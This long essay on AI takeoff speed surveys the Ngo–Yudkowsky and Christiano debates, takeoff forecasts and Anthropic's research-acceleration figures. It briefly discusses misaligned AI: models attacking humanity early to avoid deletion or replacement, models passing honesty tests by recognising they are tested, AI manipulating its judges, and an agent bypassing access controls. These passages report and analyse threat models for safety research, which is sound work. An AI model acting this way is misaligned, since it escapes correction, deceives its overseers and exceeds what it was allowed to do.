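Ngo proposed in September 2021 that the pivotal act could be to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. He and Yudkowsky spent much of that day's conversation discussing why Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than engineering molecular machines.

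Yudkowsky expected the first alignment method that works in practice to consist about 98 percent of keeping the AI from thinking about topics that it doesn't need and that are close to dangerous inventions. The other 2 percent would let it think about one dangerous topic without devising a plan that kills everybody. An AI that does alignment research would have to think about at least two dangerous topics, human psychology and the design of AI systems.

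Ngo hoped to separate solving intellectual problems from acting on the world. He thought an AI trained mainly to make predictions might understand the world better than people do, yet lack most of the machinery people use to pursue goals. The language model GPT-3 could already do some reasoning while hardly pursuing goals. He suggested that human ambition comes largely from evolution, because taking over the world resembles taking over a tribe.

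Yudkowsky compared this to building an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Even if its developers train it only on red cars, it will be able to drive blue ones too, because the skill is the same. He thought science and taking over the world have about as much in common, and that people who don't know what the two share will overestimate how good an AI can get at science without also becoming able to take over the world.

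Ngo replied that ignorance can also mislead in the other direction, because people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that somebody who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any thinking being can both see and hear. He also admitted that he had never had much luck explaining what science and world conquest have in common. Without that explanation, the comparison with cars gives readers little reason to share his view.

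Ngo then described a scientist AI that works well for hours or days but loses track of what it is doing after a week, because nobody trained it to keep going. Yudkowsky said he would include such limits among his precautions, but he didn't think all the precautions together would make the AI safe. He recalled that the developers of one language model had trained it on passages of roughly 380 tokens (pieces of words) and found that it could handle about 4,000.

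Commercial pressure is another problem for Ngo's idea. Customers pay for agents that can work for a long time without supervision, and the best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A company that wanted a forgetful scientist would have to give up an ability that its competitors sell.

### An AI that only does mathematics

Yudkowsky was less worried about mathematics. If aliens offered an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, he saw a plausible way to save the world. Developers could build a system that learns an enormous number of shallow patterns by practising on proofs, and add a program like AlphaZero to direct the search. The system might succeed without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do.

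Ngo saw theorem-proving as the clearest case of a scientific problem and alignment as a particularly hard one. Yudkowsky thought the two had very little in common, and between them they named three ways in which science is riskier than proving theorems:

- People have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a formal proof.
- A scientist makes up hypotheses about the real world, so the AI has to model that world.
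- A scientist usually has to think up experiments, which means planning actions for their consequences.

Yudkowsky said that an AI that does science only by analysing data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran would be more dangerous than a mathematician, but maybe less dangerous than an active scientist. He knew of no pivotal act that such an AI could perform.

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how much of this work needs deep thought. Yudkowsky's examples of deep thought were throwing away the generalisations behind one's earlier answers, inventing new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. Ngo predicted that AI could do mathematics shallowly, as it does Go. Yudkowsky also felt that mathematics is shallower than science, but he pointed out that AI had mastered Go and not mathematics.

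Nate Soares, who moderated, suggested that the real disagreement might be about how useful shallow thinking becomes before anything dangerous happens. Yudkowsky could imagine a skilful scientist that thinks 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but he said he would be surprised to see one. He thought an AI that could write correct scientific papers would probably have been trained too much for its thinking to still be shallow enough to be safe.

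### What progress in mathematics and experiments shows

AI has since become much better at mathematics. An OpenAI language model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in natural language rather than using the kind of specialised theorem prover Yudkowsky had in mind.

Ngo was right that AI could make great progress in mathematics without killing anybody. Yudkowsky had allowed for that, so it does little to weaken his view, and such proofs don't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. If mathematics at this level takes deep thought, language models can now do deep thinking while still mostly doing what their developers want. But if shallow thought is enough, their success is little evidence about whether AI can do alignment research.

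Mathematicians can also use an AI that usually fails. Suppose it tries 1,000 problems and solves 100. If it writes its proofs in a form that a program can check, people can easily discard the 900 failures. Alignment researchers have no such program for most of their questions. If an AI proposed 1,000 ways to align its successor and 100 were sound, somebody would still have to work out which ones.

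Experiments are closer to the daily work of an alignment researcher. AI agents can now run many machine-learning experiments without human input, and they have done so without causing a catastrophe. This is some evidence for Christiano's view, although running an experiment takes less judgement than choosing a good one.

Training an AI to choose good experiments, or testing whether it does, requires a way to measure what the experiments achieved. This is often the hard part in alignment. For example, a model may do well on an honesty test because it is honest or because it recognised that it was being tested.

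An AI might be good at pursuing questions that people give it but poor at judging which questions and findings matter. Such an AI could save alignment researchers a lot of work, but they would still have to decide what to research.

It would also be a poor reviewer if it judged the work of other AIs too generously, as an OpenAI grader did when it accepted answers an agent had obtained by bypassing access controls.

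### Whether alignment research would keep pace

Christiano expects AI to help with alignment in small ways, by generating ideas, noticing problems with them and suggesting changes, well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can double that pace, he expects it to be able to greatly speed up alignment research too. He therefore rejects the argument that AI self-improvement would quickly lead to a lethal situation.

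He agrees with Yudkowsky that this doesn't make the problem go away, because AIs may fail to solve alignment just as people have. He had also written that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it had a superhuman understanding of most of the world, but he withdrew that claim after a commenter questioned it. He still thought AI's contribution might be large compared with humans', but expected people to have plenty left to add.

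Kosoy doubts that capabilities research and safety research will accelerate together. Objectives may be much easier to specify formally in capabilities research, and developers can train an AI on a formal objective. They can reward an AI for making another model run faster or make fewer errors, but they have no comparable score for making that model trustworthy.

If Kosoy is right, help from AI could make matters worse. Suppose that at the pace of human researchers, dangerous AI is four years away and alignment needs six years of work. Developers would finish two-thirds of the alignment work in time. If AI doubles the speed of both AI research and alignment research, dangerous AI arrives in two years, and they still finish two-thirds. If it makes AI research three times as fast but alignment research only one and a half times as fast, dangerous AI arrives in 16 months, and they finish one-third.

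So the important quantity is how much AI speeds up alignment compared with everything else. Companies have some control over this, because they decide how much computing power and how many AI agents each kind of research gets.

Takeoff speed matters in its own right when part of the alignment work has to go at human speed. Suppose dangerous AI and a solution to alignment are both four years away at today's pace, but one of the four years of alignment work consists of people arguing about results and deciding what to trust. If AI doubles the speed of everything else, dangerous AI arrives after 24 months and the solution after 30. If AI makes everything else ten times as fast, dangerous AI arrives after just under five months and the solution after almost 16. AI research also has slow steps, such as building data centres, so the actual gap might be smaller.

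Much of the work left to humans is checking what AIs propose. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is too pessimistic about this, because in almost every field people find checking a solution far easier than coming up with one. He also suggests training AIs to raise compelling objections to one another's proposals. He doesn't think this depends on the AIs' goodwill, since developers can keep searching until they find a good critic.

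Yudkowsky expects an AI that strong to also be good at manipulating its judges. Christiano thinks it is more likely to become superhuman at research first, because developers will train it mainly for research and give it research tools. Many copies would also work on the research together, whereas an AI trying to win a debate would often have to manipulate people alone.

Christiano also hopes to divide a large task into small steps that people can check separately, like the lines of a proof. Kosoy thinks proofs are a poor model for this, because a reader judging a long informal argument may first have to learn a new way of thinking about the subject, and nobody can learn that from one small piece. The evidence from mathematics can't answer her objection, since checking each step is enough for a formal proof.

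### Demonstrating the danger

AI can also help by giving people better evidence of the risk. Ngo expected much clearer options for controlling AI to appear as people learned more about how it develops. Before modern machine learning, he said, few people thought of limiting computing power because clever algorithms seemed more important. He compared this to nuclear arms control. Nobody could have described a good system before knowing how a bomb is made, but people could make far more effective plans once they understood how to enrich uranium.

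Carl Shulman, also in that conversation, brought up the biological weapons treaty. It has no provisions for verification because the great powers didn't care much about those weapons, whereas the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties included checks that worked. He thought the AI equivalent would be governments signing an unenforced statement of safety principles and then building AGI in dangerous ways anyway. Yudkowsky found this very plausible.

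After a convincing demonstration, governments may therefore make promises long before they accept inspections. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 left no doubt about what nuclear weapons could do, but governments did not open the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature until 1968. They could respond faster to AI, especially if AI helped them negotiate and monitor an agreement. But Ngo expected AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it is so much more useful. This route probably depends on a slow takeoff more than Christiano's other two do.

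### Free energy

Christiano uses the physics term "free energy" for opportunities that nobody has used yet, such as jobs that AI could do but people still do, or computers with unpatched security flaws. An uncontrolled AI could grow very quickly by seizing these opportunities, but it would have fewer left to seize if aligned AIs had already taken most of them.

In Christiano's examples, aligned AIs would take the jobs that unaligned ones could have done, improve the technology of armies and police forces so that a rogue AI has no great advantage, and make computers very hard to hack. At worst, he says, they would quickly break into any vulnerable machine themselves, so that nobody else could use it.

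One sympathetic commenter agreed that a more efficient stock market leaves less money for a rogue AI to make, but worried that an intelligent attacker will look for the weakest point. If defenders close 990 of 1,000 ways into a system, a random fault is far less likely to do harm, but an attacker still has ten to choose from. The commenter also thought the great powers would prepare for attacks they might make on one another. None of them wants to release a plague that kills everybody, so they may neglect defences against one. An advanced economy can also be fragile, because its supply chains evolved to be profitable in peacetime.

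Another critic of Christiano's argument pointed out that aligned AIs might leave the free energy unused even if they could take it. One reason is that people may not trust them enough. The owners of an AI that seems aligned might still refuse to let it secure their nuclear weapons, hack into an enemy's, or redesign itself without limit. An uncontrolled AI would not need anyone's permission. A slow takeoff gives people time to build trust, but some caution will be justified as long as they can't be sure an AI is aligned.

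Law and custom may also forbid the defence. The only protection against self-replicating machines might be to release defensive machines that spread across the natural world, harm wildlife and cross national borders. The critic doubted that people would release them, or even look for a trick like melting the world's GPUs. A slow takeoff gives governments more chances to change the law, but they rarely accept a large and certain harm to avoid a danger they have never seen.

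More time may not help at all where attack and defence are different tasks. Nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, so aligned AIs can't make that attack unavailable by carrying it out first. They would have to prevent it, which could be much harder. Protecting a power grid could likewise be much harder than destroying one. Defence might also be easier than attack, and nobody knows the balance in most of these areas, but an attacker can choose the area that most favours attack.

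A reply to this criticism concluded that the only way to use up some free energy may look much like a pivotal act. There may be no acceptable way to use up the rest, in which case people would have to prevent any equally capable unaligned AI from existing. The writer called this plausibly the main crux between pivotal acts and gradual risk reduction. It is a better candidate for the crux than takeoff speed alone. Gradual strengthening can work even in a fairly quick takeoff if every important attack has an affordable and lawful defence, but a slow takeoff only postpones the problem if one important attack has no such defence.

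The writer also noted that disaster could come suddenly even if AI's capabilities rise smoothly. Suppose the world's defences can stop any AI with a capability level below 100, and the most capable uncontrolled AI starts at 50 and improves by 5 percent a month. Any attack fails for the first 14 months, and in the fifteenth month one can succeed, although the AI's rate of improvement hasn't changed. If the defences improve by 3 percent a month, an attack can't succeed for about three years, and if they improve by 5 percent, it never can. Steadily improving defences is therefore valuable, provided the improvements apply to the attack that the AI would choose.

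Weaker AIs might attack and fail before more dangerous ones arrive. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers it plausible that misaligned AIs will attack while they are no stronger than humanity. An AI that expects its developer to delete it may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat, and others may overestimate themselves. The post cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggests that a model may have to act at the first opportunity if it knows its developer will replace it within months.

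If Ord is right, rapid progress gives each model less time before it is replaced, so the scenario Kokotajlo describes, in which models wait for a good moment to rebel, is less likely. However, a model that expects its successor to share its goals doesn't have this reason to hurry.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

AI saves defenders time in computer security. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. News leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before websites could install the fixes.

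AI speeds up some steps in such a repair much more than others.

| Step | How AI changes it | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Much faster, also for attackers | Very little |
| Writing the fix | Faster | Making sure that it closes the whole flaw |
| Testing the fix | Partly faster | Trying it with many old programs that may depend on the faulty code |
| Warning people | Hardly faster | Deciding whom to tell, and keeping the secret until the fix is ready |
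| Installing the fix | Faster where updates are automatic | Reaching millions of separate operators, some of whom no longer look after their sites |

Slow installation of security fixes matters because publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Suppose that every week, half of the remaining vulnerable sites install the fix. If attackers need four weeks to develop an attack, about 6 percent of sites are still vulnerable when they are ready. If AI lets them develop it in one day, 91 percent are still vulnerable. Doubling the speed of installation would only lower this to 82 percent. To get back to 6 percent, half of the remaining sites would have to install the fix every six hours.

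So the same AI can help attackers more than defenders for a while, even if both have equal access. In this case the defenders coped. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks on real sites. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. This defence is crude, but it works immediately and doesn't require AI.

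The balance should shift toward defenders over a longer period. Sites that install the fix are permanently safe from those two flaws, and defenders can use AI to look for others before attackers find them. After several years of such work, a dangerous AI would find far fewer ways in, unless companies release so much new code that they add flaws faster than they remove them.

Some repairs take much longer than installing an update. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption methods that protect the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They said the public was in no immediate danger and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

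Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move to those standards, but only to the first half of 2027. So even the organisations that made the discovery may need six months or more to protect themselves, and most others will probably take longer. Both companies are keeping their methods secret in the meantime, but this protects everyone else only until a third developer's AI finds similar weaknesses, as two developers' AIs already have independently.

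## How fast takeoff looks from the evidence of 2025 and 2026

How long people will have for such repairs depends partly on whether AI can speed up its own development. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments. This work makes the next model more capable, and that model can do more of the research on its successor. If the effect is strong enough, progress will keep accelerating even without more chips.

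### The returns parameter

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, describe the strength of this feedback loop with a number, *r*, which is how many times AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software here means algorithms, training data and everything else that makes AI better, except computing power ("compute"). Software has doubled when the same chips can do as much research as twice as many copies of the old AI.

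Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each doubling of software then doubles the research workforce. But improvements get harder to find, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. Since the workforce has doubled, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long as the one before.

If *r* is 2, the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much work as the previous one and 71 percent as much time. If *r* is 1, it takes twice as much work and the same amount of time. If *r* is 0.5, it takes four times as much work and twice as much time. The next table shows what happens if the first doubling takes three months.

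| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 2.1 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months | 7.7 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 45 months |

If the trend in the first row continued indefinitely, the improvement in software would become infinite in about ten months. Software can't improve forever, so Davidson and Houlden have *r* fall towards zero as software approaches its limit. They also assume that researchers get in one another's way, so doubling the workforce less than doubles its output. This brings the rows closer together, but progress still accelerates only if *r* is above 1.

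### Compute and experiment time

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. Suppose a project takes ten days of thinking and ten days of running experiments. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person would cut the total from 20 days to just over ten. Even instant thinking could only halve the total time, unless the AI could learn as much from smaller or fewer experiments.

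Davidson and Houlden assume that better thinking can always make up for some of the missing experiments. They imagine replacing every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able AIs that each think 30 times as fast. In their model, this 900-fold increase in research labour makes software progress only about 15 times as fast. After comparing this result with surveys and other estimates, they settled on a median speedup of 8 times, with a range of 2 to 32.

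Training takes time too. A discovery about how to train models can't speed up research until somebody has trained a model with it. If a training run takes three months, companies can complete at most four rounds of discovery and training a year. They can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs, but each new model then improves by less.

### Davidson's model from 2023

Two years earlier, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson had tried to model the whole takeoff, including chips and investment. He ranked AI systems by effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. His central guess was that training an AI able to do every job would take about 10^35 operations. He thought an AI able to do 20 percent of jobs would most likely need about one ten-thousandth as much.

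Davidson then used the model to calculate how quickly investment, better chips and AI's own research would close that gap. He borrowed a formula economists use to model automation, in which the tasks AI can't yet do slow down the rest. The result was his forecast of about three years, with superintelligence at most a year later.

A rough calculation shows why he expected the last part to be so quick. He supposed that doubling the quality of AI software would by then take 4 million years of human research. But the chips used to train a human-level AI could afterwards run around 100 million copies of it, which could do that much research in a few weeks.

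Davidson's model put human-level AI in the early 2040s, which now looks too late because compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed. With newer data, the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). That doesn't show whether he was right about takeoff speed, since the period he was modelling has hardly begun. Yudkowsky's institute also made the more basic objection that a new kind of AI might learn so much better than current ones that estimates based on compute would no longer apply.

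### Forethought's estimate

Davidson and Houlden, writing for Forethought, looked only at what happens after AI can do all AI research. They ran many simulations with different values for the initial speed-up, for *r* and for the distance to the limits of software. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years' progress would. A "year of progress" means as much as AI has recently gained in a year from software and compute together.

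Their estimate of *r* started from Epoch AI's data on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They multiplied this by two, because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raised it again to allow for improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered it, mostly because researchers in this scenario get no new hardware and because most fields become harder to improve as they mature. This gave a median of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

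That median is close to the threshold and depends heavily on the multiplication by two. Small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7, which would give an *r* of about 1.0, while studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, which would give 1.5. So the available evidence can't settle whether progress would accelerate after the initial jump, though the jump alone could be large.

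Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite as sceptics, doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. The scenario also assumes that nobody pauses to understand what the AIs have found or to check that it is safe. But it holds compute constant, which probably makes the estimate too low.

### The *AI 2027* forecast and its replacements

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with a much faster takeoff. They listed the milestones between an AI that codes better than the best programmers and a superintelligence. For each step, they estimated how long people would need without AI and how much AI would speed them up. If people would need four years and AI makes research ten times as fast, the step takes about five months. Their central forecast for the whole sequence was about 13 months. Davidson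 and Houlden gave roughly a 20 percent chance to something faster.

In December 2025, the same group, now called the AI Futures Project, replaced this method with a model built around what it calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Once AI has automated coding, progress is limited more by compute than by coding speed, so the choice of experiments matters more.

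Under the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, improvements in research taste alone were too weak to cause an explosion. Each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20 percent longer than the last, whereas in *AI 2027* each took about 30 percent less time than the last. The doublings got faster in 38 percent of his simulations. In the rest, a takeoff could still continue because the model includes growth in compute, but it would usually be slower.

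Lifland then adjusted the results by judgement, mainly because the model left out AI's effects on chip production and the rest of the economy. He gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within one year of an AI able to replace a company's entire coding staff, and a 60 percent chance within three years. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates. He expected little new evidence about takeoff during 2026 and thought disputes about how to model it mattered more than exact parameter values.

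In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project accounted for the time needed for training runs, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. After seeing early results from a new test, Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI research taste improves, which had the opposite effect. Claude Opus 5.5 has since outperformed the best of 24 human experts at choosing experiments on TasteVal, published in October, which suggests that his estimate should rise further.

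The update also compared events with *AI 2027* and found them moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At 75 percent, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027. Kokotajlo made a separate estimate from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. He thought AI made them twice as fast, that the gain (the speed multiple minus one) doubled every five months, and that a 20-fold speedup would mean full automation. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to the 19 needed for full automation in about 21 months.

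But nobody knows the starting multiple well. Full automation would take about 44 months if the multiple was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound, and 13 months if it was 4, the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's employees. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so a government that slowed it down would not prove them wrong.

The forecasts start from different points, which makes them look further apart than they are.

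| Forecast | Starting point | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI able to do 20 percent of jobs | About 3 years to all jobs, then 1 to 12 months to superintelligence |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI better at coding than the best programmers | About 13 months to superintelligence |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | AI able to do all AI research | 60 percent chance of over 3 years' progress within a year |
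| Lifland, December 2025 | AI able to replace all of a company's coders | 30 percent chance of superintelligence within 1 year, 60 percent within 3 |

None of the four estimates gives much support to a takeoff lasting only days. Davidson and Lifland both think it is quite likely to last between a few months and a few years, and Lifland gives a 40 percent chance that it lasts longer. The forecasters know one another's work and rely on some of the same data, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than four independent estimates would be.

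### What Anthropic has measured

The most detailed public figures on AI's role in AI research come from Anthropic. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

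Claude was writing 80 percent of Anthropic's code by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In a securities filing, Anthropic put the share at over 90 percent for September and reported that its engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement at difficult points in real research projects. The Next Web reports that Claude's choice of what to do next matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

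Anthropic said in August that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, then spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

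This is compatible with what Anthropic said in August. METR compared two periods, and an AI company's pace can also rise because it has more chips and staff. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also warns that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

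### Why the share of work is not the speed of progress

A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that engineers whose AI writes 90 percent of their code are probably less than twice as productive as they would be without it, because much of that code would not otherwise have been worth writing. Suppose a team writes 100 useful programs a year, then gets an AI that writes another 900, mostly small tools that nobody would have paid a programmer to make. AI now writes 90 percent of the team's programs, but the team's main project may progress hardly any faster.

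The 26 percent figure has the same problem. If the work had stayed the same and people did the other 74 percent at their old speed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. But AI also changes which work is worth doing, as a commenter on Redwood Research's blog pointed out, and the tasks left to people may be the ones that limit the overall pace.

According to TokenFeed's *Claude now writes 90% of Anthropic's code*, Anthropic said that an earlier eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstated the real gain. The company also thought its employees' estimate of a fourfold gain was somewhat too high.

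Even a true fourfold productivity gain would make progress less than four times as fast. In the project with ten days of thinking and ten of experiments, it would cut the total from 20 days to 12.5, making the project 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this far too pessimistic and guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough to double it.

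Tests of the models themselves avoid this problem, but their results also conflict. The Next Web cites METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months instead of every seven, which raises growth from 3.3-fold to about eightfold a year. The AI Futures Project's 2026 update puts the current pace on Epoch AI's capabilities index at 15 points a year, barely above the average of 14 since late 2024.

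Kokotajlo thought the length of tasks AI can complete was growing faster probably because companies had spent much more on reinforcement learning since 2024. They can't keep increasing that spending at the same rate once it makes up most of their training budget, so he expected the growth in task length to slow again. He considered it possible, but unlikely, that the trend was the start of the sharp rise that some theories predict.

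OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. It has fallen over time at both companies. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. It could therefore miss an acceleration from that stage, where models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

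Better measurements may still not give much warning. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that the public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

### World output and employment

This acceleration is not yet visible in figures for the whole economy. World output is still growing by about 3 percent a year, and unemployment in the United States was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America.

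AI companies' revenue is growing extremely fast, but from a small base. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the following quarter. Their combined annualized revenue is at least $67 billion, or about 0.06 percent of world output of around $120 trillion. Even if that revenue tripled every year, it would take more than two years to reach 1 percent.

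Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect this kind of delay to continue. They think AI will keep improving quickly and will transform society, but that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic AI still has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

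They also see a growing gap between AI performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and performance on open-ended tasks. In November, Epoch AI found that none of six leading models met its standard for employees when doing Epoch's own work, which is consistent with this gap.

Their argument explains well why economic statistics show little effect from AI. In 2021 Yudkowsky also expected regulation to limit AI's effect on output for a long time, but he thought a catastrophe could come anyway. The disagreement is over whether AI can become overwhelmingly powerful before hospitals and banks adopt it. An AI company that automates its own research needs the cooperation of only a few thousand people, most of whom already use AI every day. It still needs people to review the work, which could become the slowest step, and factories to make new chips.

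Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. Their view of the pace is probably right unless it does, in which case the small economic effects so far offer little reassurance. Cotra notes that on the classic fast-takeoff view, AI improves its own software for months while physical technology hardly changes, so we would expect small economic effects on that view too. These small effects are somewhat stronger evidence against Christiano's view, on which AI transforms the economy before it can overpower anyone.

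### Christiano's test today

The world has not yet begun the four-year doubling of output that Christiano's test requires for a slow takeoff. Even if annual growth jumped to 19 percent in January 2027, the doubling would not finish until the end of 2030.

How smoothly growth rises also matters. Suppose the growth rate doubles every year from its present 3 percent, reaching 6 percent in 2027, then 12, 24 and 48. Output in 2030 would be 2.2 times that of 2026, and the first one-year doubling would begin in 2031, so this takeoff would just count as slow. If the growth rate instead tripled every year, to 9, 27, 81 and 243 percent, the first one-year doubling would begin in early 2029. Output would then be about 1.5 times its level four years earlier, so this takeoff would be fast.

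In 2021, Christiano put the odds of a fast takeoff at about 30 percent and the odds of something like Yudkowsky's picture at 10 to 20 percent. He didn't think these numbers showed much confidence, and he gave similar odds to other strange possibilities, including that growth would never explode.

In a later online discussion, one participant argued that short forecasts for powerful AI now imply a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense. Christiano expected weaker AI to transform the world first, and that clearly hasn't happened yet. If AI automates coding in 2027 and superintelligence follows within a year or two, there will hardly be time for a four-year doubling first.

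This argument is right about the definition, provided that superintelligence then makes output double within a year. But it depends on forecasts that could easily be several years too early, and on growth staying near 3 percent until superintelligence arrives. Another participant replied that takeoff has already begun in a form nobody modelled, with AI far ahead of most people at programming and mathematics but still behind them at other things. Such a takeoff could give people years of experience with powerful AI and still be fast by Christiano's test.

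## What an intermediate takeoff implies for strategy

Neither a pivotal act nor gradual strengthening is very well suited to a takeoff that lasts a few months to a few years, a length Davidson and Lifland consider quite likely. A hypothetical schedule helps show why.

### A two-year schedule

Suppose AI capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, then in 1.5. Christiano described the same halving pattern in 2021. If it continued, all the doublings would take 24 months in total, although AI would reach some limit before then. Suppose also that developers need three months to find the cause of a safety problem, fix it and check the fix.

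The table shows how many iterations fit into each doubling. In the last two columns, AI speeds up some or all of the work in proportion to its capability at the start of the doubling.

| Doubling | Length in months | Ends in month | Iterations if a fix takes 3 months | If AI speeds up 2 of the 3 months | If AI speeds up all 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 6 | 18 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
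| Third | 3 | 21 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 22.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4 |

If a fix takes three months, eight iterations fit into the two years, and six of them are over by month 18. Developers therefore do most of their learning on systems no more than four times as capable as the first. The capability gain per iteration also rises, from 19 percent in the first doubling to 41 percent in the second and 100 percent in the third. A fix that developers begin in month 21 is ready in month 24, by which time the series has ended.

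The earlier estimate of a 78 percent chance of success in a two-year takeoff assumed that all eight iterations were equally useful. The iterations are not equally useful on this schedule, because the last two must handle most of the growth in capability.

If AI sped up the whole fix, developers would always get four iterations per doubling. But people will probably insist on doing some of the work themselves, such as deciding whether to trust the result. If that takes them a month, the number of iterations per doubling still falls below one, and AI's help delays this by only one doubling, which by then lasts six weeks. If people could do their part in a week and leave the rest to AI, they could fit two and a half iterations into the fourth doubling. Preparing the human part in advance could therefore help more than speeding up the AI part further.

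### Early warnings and late power

On this schedule, many companies and governments can use and study precursors for 18 months before the dangerous AI arrives, whereas people who rely on a pivotal act tend to imagine it arriving in an unprepared world. During the first year, a competitor seven months behind has at least two-thirds of the leader's capability, so nobody is far enough ahead to overrule the others.

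By month 22.5 the same competitor has less than a fifth, so a lead that meant little in the first year may become decisive in the second. Defences can also arrive too late. If a new protection takes six months to install, people who start in month 12 finish in month 18, but those who wait for a serious attack in month 18 finish in month 24, when the series is over. This is a problem for gradual strengthening, because its supporters expect many improvements to follow visible failures.

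Christiano's expectation of years, or possibly only months, is close to this schedule. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he says that this pace makes alignment harder and that people don't seem collectively prepared for it. AI's share of intellectual work could go from a tiny minority to a large majority in a few years. He also thinks there is a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup. He expects less than a year between a world where AI only does research and one full of AI-controlled killer robots.

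Yudkowsky allowed for up to two years between the first dangerous AI and its spread to too many developers. So they could agree on a schedule like this one and still disagree about what people could get done in that time.

### Many actors instead of one

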